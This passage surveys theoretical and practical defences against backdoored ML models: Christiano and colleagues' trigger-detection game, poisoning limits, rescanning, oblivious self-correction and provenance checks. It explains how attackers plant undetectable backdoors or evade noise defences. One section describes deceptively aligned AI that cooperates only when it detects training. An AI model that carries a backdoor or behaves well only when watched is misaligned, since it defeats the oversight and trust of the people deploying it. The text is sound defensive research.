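Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. She receives one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger, as a filter would. They chose this task because undetectable backdoors can make it impossible to judge a model without such an input. The task takes the form of a game:

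1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from this distribution, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half. She wins if she correctly decides which pair she has.

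Both functions must come from a fixed family, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. If the defender has unlimited computing time, her best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )

Here d is the family's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family's functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor.

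The defender can reach this level by training several new functions and taking a majority vote. She labels a random sample of inputs with the function she received, learns a new function from the sample, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. Since the received function rarely differs from the original, most samples of the right size contain no altered labels, and the prediction reflects the original function's output. She repeats this with fresh samples and treats the input as a trigger if most predictions differ from the received function's output.

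In Christiano and colleagues' proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and the defender's chance of losing is at most roughly 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the share of inputs on which the original and backdoored functions disagree. If they disagree on one input in a million, the bound is 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000, but for a VC dimension of 100,000 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Large neural networks are very flexible, which means a high VC dimension, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that alter an extremely small share of inputs.

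### Learning, obfuscation and the random trigger

The VC dimension also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the family, so without limits on computing time, defence and learning are about equally hard. With realistic limits, any family that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, because the defender only has to learn and take a vote. Some families can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

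Defence can be quicker when the model is a decision tree. If inputs are uniformly random, half of them go each way at every yes-or-no question, so in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, the chance that an input goes through 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. A backdoor has to separate its trigger, x*, from almost all other inputs. If x* had a short path in both the original and the altered tree, the two trees would also disagree on every other input with the same answers to the questions on those paths. So x* must have a long path in at least one of the trees, and a long path is unlikely in the original. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if its path is too long.

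Boolean circuits of polynomial size are at the other extreme and can represent any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed size. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for this family, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. Choudhary and colleagues mention earlier work that uses this obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks, including language models, but they consider the method impractical.

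All of the positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. Suppose instead that the attacker sees the trigger x* first, and that each function in the family returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. He can choose the f whose special input is x*, then an f* with a different special input picked at random. The two functions differ only on their special inputs, and f* returns 0 on x*. The defender sees a function with a random special input, along with an unrelated input on which it returns 0. She would normally see the same thing with an untouched function, so she can do no better than guess.

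In this example, the attacker wins by removing an oddity from the original function instead of adding one. If the trigger is picked at random after the attacker has chosen f, x* is almost certainly an ordinary input for f, so the oddity has to be in f*.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the attacks that Neural Cleanse was built to find, because real attackers choose their own triggers. Although the BadNets attack works with many different patches, a stop sign with a yellow square is still not a random draw from ordinary photographs.

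Christiano and colleagues see a similar gap in the application that motivated their work, deceptive alignment, for which they use backdoors as an analogy. A deceptively aligned AI system would learn to cooperate when it detects signs of being in training and stop when those signs are missing. The inputs on which it misbehaves would not be chosen at random. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about methods like the decision tree check, which examine how a model arrives at its answer.

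### Poisoning the data or controlling the training

The cryptographic attacks require an attacker who can influence the random numbers used in training or write the weights himself. Someone who slips poisoned examples into a web-scraped dataset can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this weaker attacker can't keep the rule for his triggers secret the way a cryptographic key stays secret.

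The argument treats poisoning as a way to teach a model, through labelled examples, the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. Such a defender can therefore reconstruct any rule that the attacker's model can learn, and poisoning can't teach a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because information about it reaches the model only through the labels.

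Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

The defender in this argument has many inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, whereas a Neural Cleanse user has no triggered inputs. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting a backdoor, and makes a claim only about reconstruction. In one set of experiments, the defender could use labels from an existing trigger inversion method instead of the true labels for moderately complex rules, but needed more examples as the rules became more complex. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key.

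Many attackers fall between the two extremes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker changes a piece of the training code and never sees the training data or the finished model. A company that trains on its own computers with trusted data could still run such code if it came with an open-source library, so it has reason to scan the finished model.

### Scanning later and varying the detector

The obvious defense against a dormant backdoor is to scan the model again after adapting it. Each user would have to do this, since the original model's publisher can't scan versions that don't exist yet. A company that adapts one model to 20 tasks would need 20 scans, and Neural Cleanse can take days on a large classifier. Help Net Security reports no scans of adapted models, so it isn't clear how well rescanning would work. The study proposes other checks, such as testing the adaptation and the trigger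 separately to see whether the model misbehaves only when both are present.

A defender can also use several detectors, or keep her choice secret. The same study gives some support for using several, because a third detector, MNTD, caught the larger infected models with high probability, although it missed most of the smaller ones. However, each additional detector takes computing time and adds false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, a defender who rejects any model that either one flags loses nearly 10% of clean models.

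The drawback of secrecy is that outside researchers can't test the detector. Secrecy also helps only while the attacker guesses wrong about the defence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* describes this problem for a defence that adds random noise to each input to mask the trigger. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes are. If the attacker knows how much noise to expect, he can prepare a backdoor that survives it, and adding much more noise could make the model useless on ordinary inputs. Secrecy and variety don't help against an undetectable backdoor, since the theorem covers every efficient detector.

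A defender gains more by making random choices after the attacker has delivered the model than by keeping the method secret. The voting defence in Christiano and colleagues' game succeeds even though the attacker knows exactly how it works, because he can't predict which samples the defender will draw.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. I-BAU and Adversarial Neuron Pruning also repair a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, but neither comes with a proof that the repair works.

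The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap around after 99, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and uses the program to compute 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which wraps around to 65. She then uses it to add 77 and 65, which gives 42. Each of the three results has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

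Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same principle to models that predict a number, provided that the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Let x* be an input that the attacker may have chosen:

1. Draw two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Get the model's predictions for both and extend the straight line through them to x*.
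3. Repeat with new pairs and take the median of the results.

An attacker who makes the model wrong at a particular input x* can't also make it wrong on many random inputs without lowering its overall accuracy, which the defender can measure. The defender can correct the model's output at x* without its weights or any labelled examples, and the number of queries she needs doesn't grow with n, the number of values in each input. Learning a linear function from scratch would require at least on the order of n examples.

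This method loses precision because extending a line also magnifies small errors. The error at x* is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if the model is accurate to within 1/(20n) on most inputs. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, n is 3,072, so the required accuracy is about 1/61,000. An improved version magnifies errors less, but it uses labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true answers isn't malicious. For polynomials, the loss of precision grows steeply with the degree.

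Another method rebuilds the whole model instead of correcting one answer at a time. It works when the true classes follow a simple rule, such as a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few inputs.

These guarantees hold however the attacker built the backdoor, but only if the defender's assumptions about the task are correct. The attacker controls the model and may choose the input, but doesn't control the true answers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker chooses the distribution from which the input is randomly drawn. Recognising traffic signs isn't known to follow any of these simple rules, so the method can't yet replace a scan of the models Wang and colleagues tested.

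### Checking where a model came from

The remaining defence is to control a model's provenance, which covers who trained it, on what data and with what code, and whether anyone has changed the weights since. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks alongside careful data sourcing, filters and monitoring of the model in use. They also warn that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it relies on. A strict provenance policy would exclude many repackaged models, and training a replacement is expensive.

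A defender has less to check if she has a trusted copy of the original model. If the supplier claims to have changed only the file format, she can convert the original herself and compare the weights. If he claims to have fine-tuned the model, she can examine only the changes, as with LoRA adapters. The original also gives her the clean version that the defender in Eggen and colleagues' study lacks, but she may still be unable to tell a malicious change from an honest one.

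Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that users who train their own models check the computational graph, a record of the operations that the training code performs. An expert builds and signs a correct graph, and the software compares each training step with it. This should reveal the extra calculations in their attack if the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. The defense requires an expert review for each model, and the software must check every step because a backdoor can work even if the malicious code runs only some of the time.

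A customer who pays someone else to train a model could demand a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such proofs are quick to check, but according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors*, producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker changes only those numbers in the paper's strongest attacks. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

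This works when the customer knows exactly what training she wants and only lacks the computers to run it. Many customers also pay for the trainer's expertise and let him choose the data and the method. A proof that he followed his own instructions wouldn't show whether those instructions included a backdoor.
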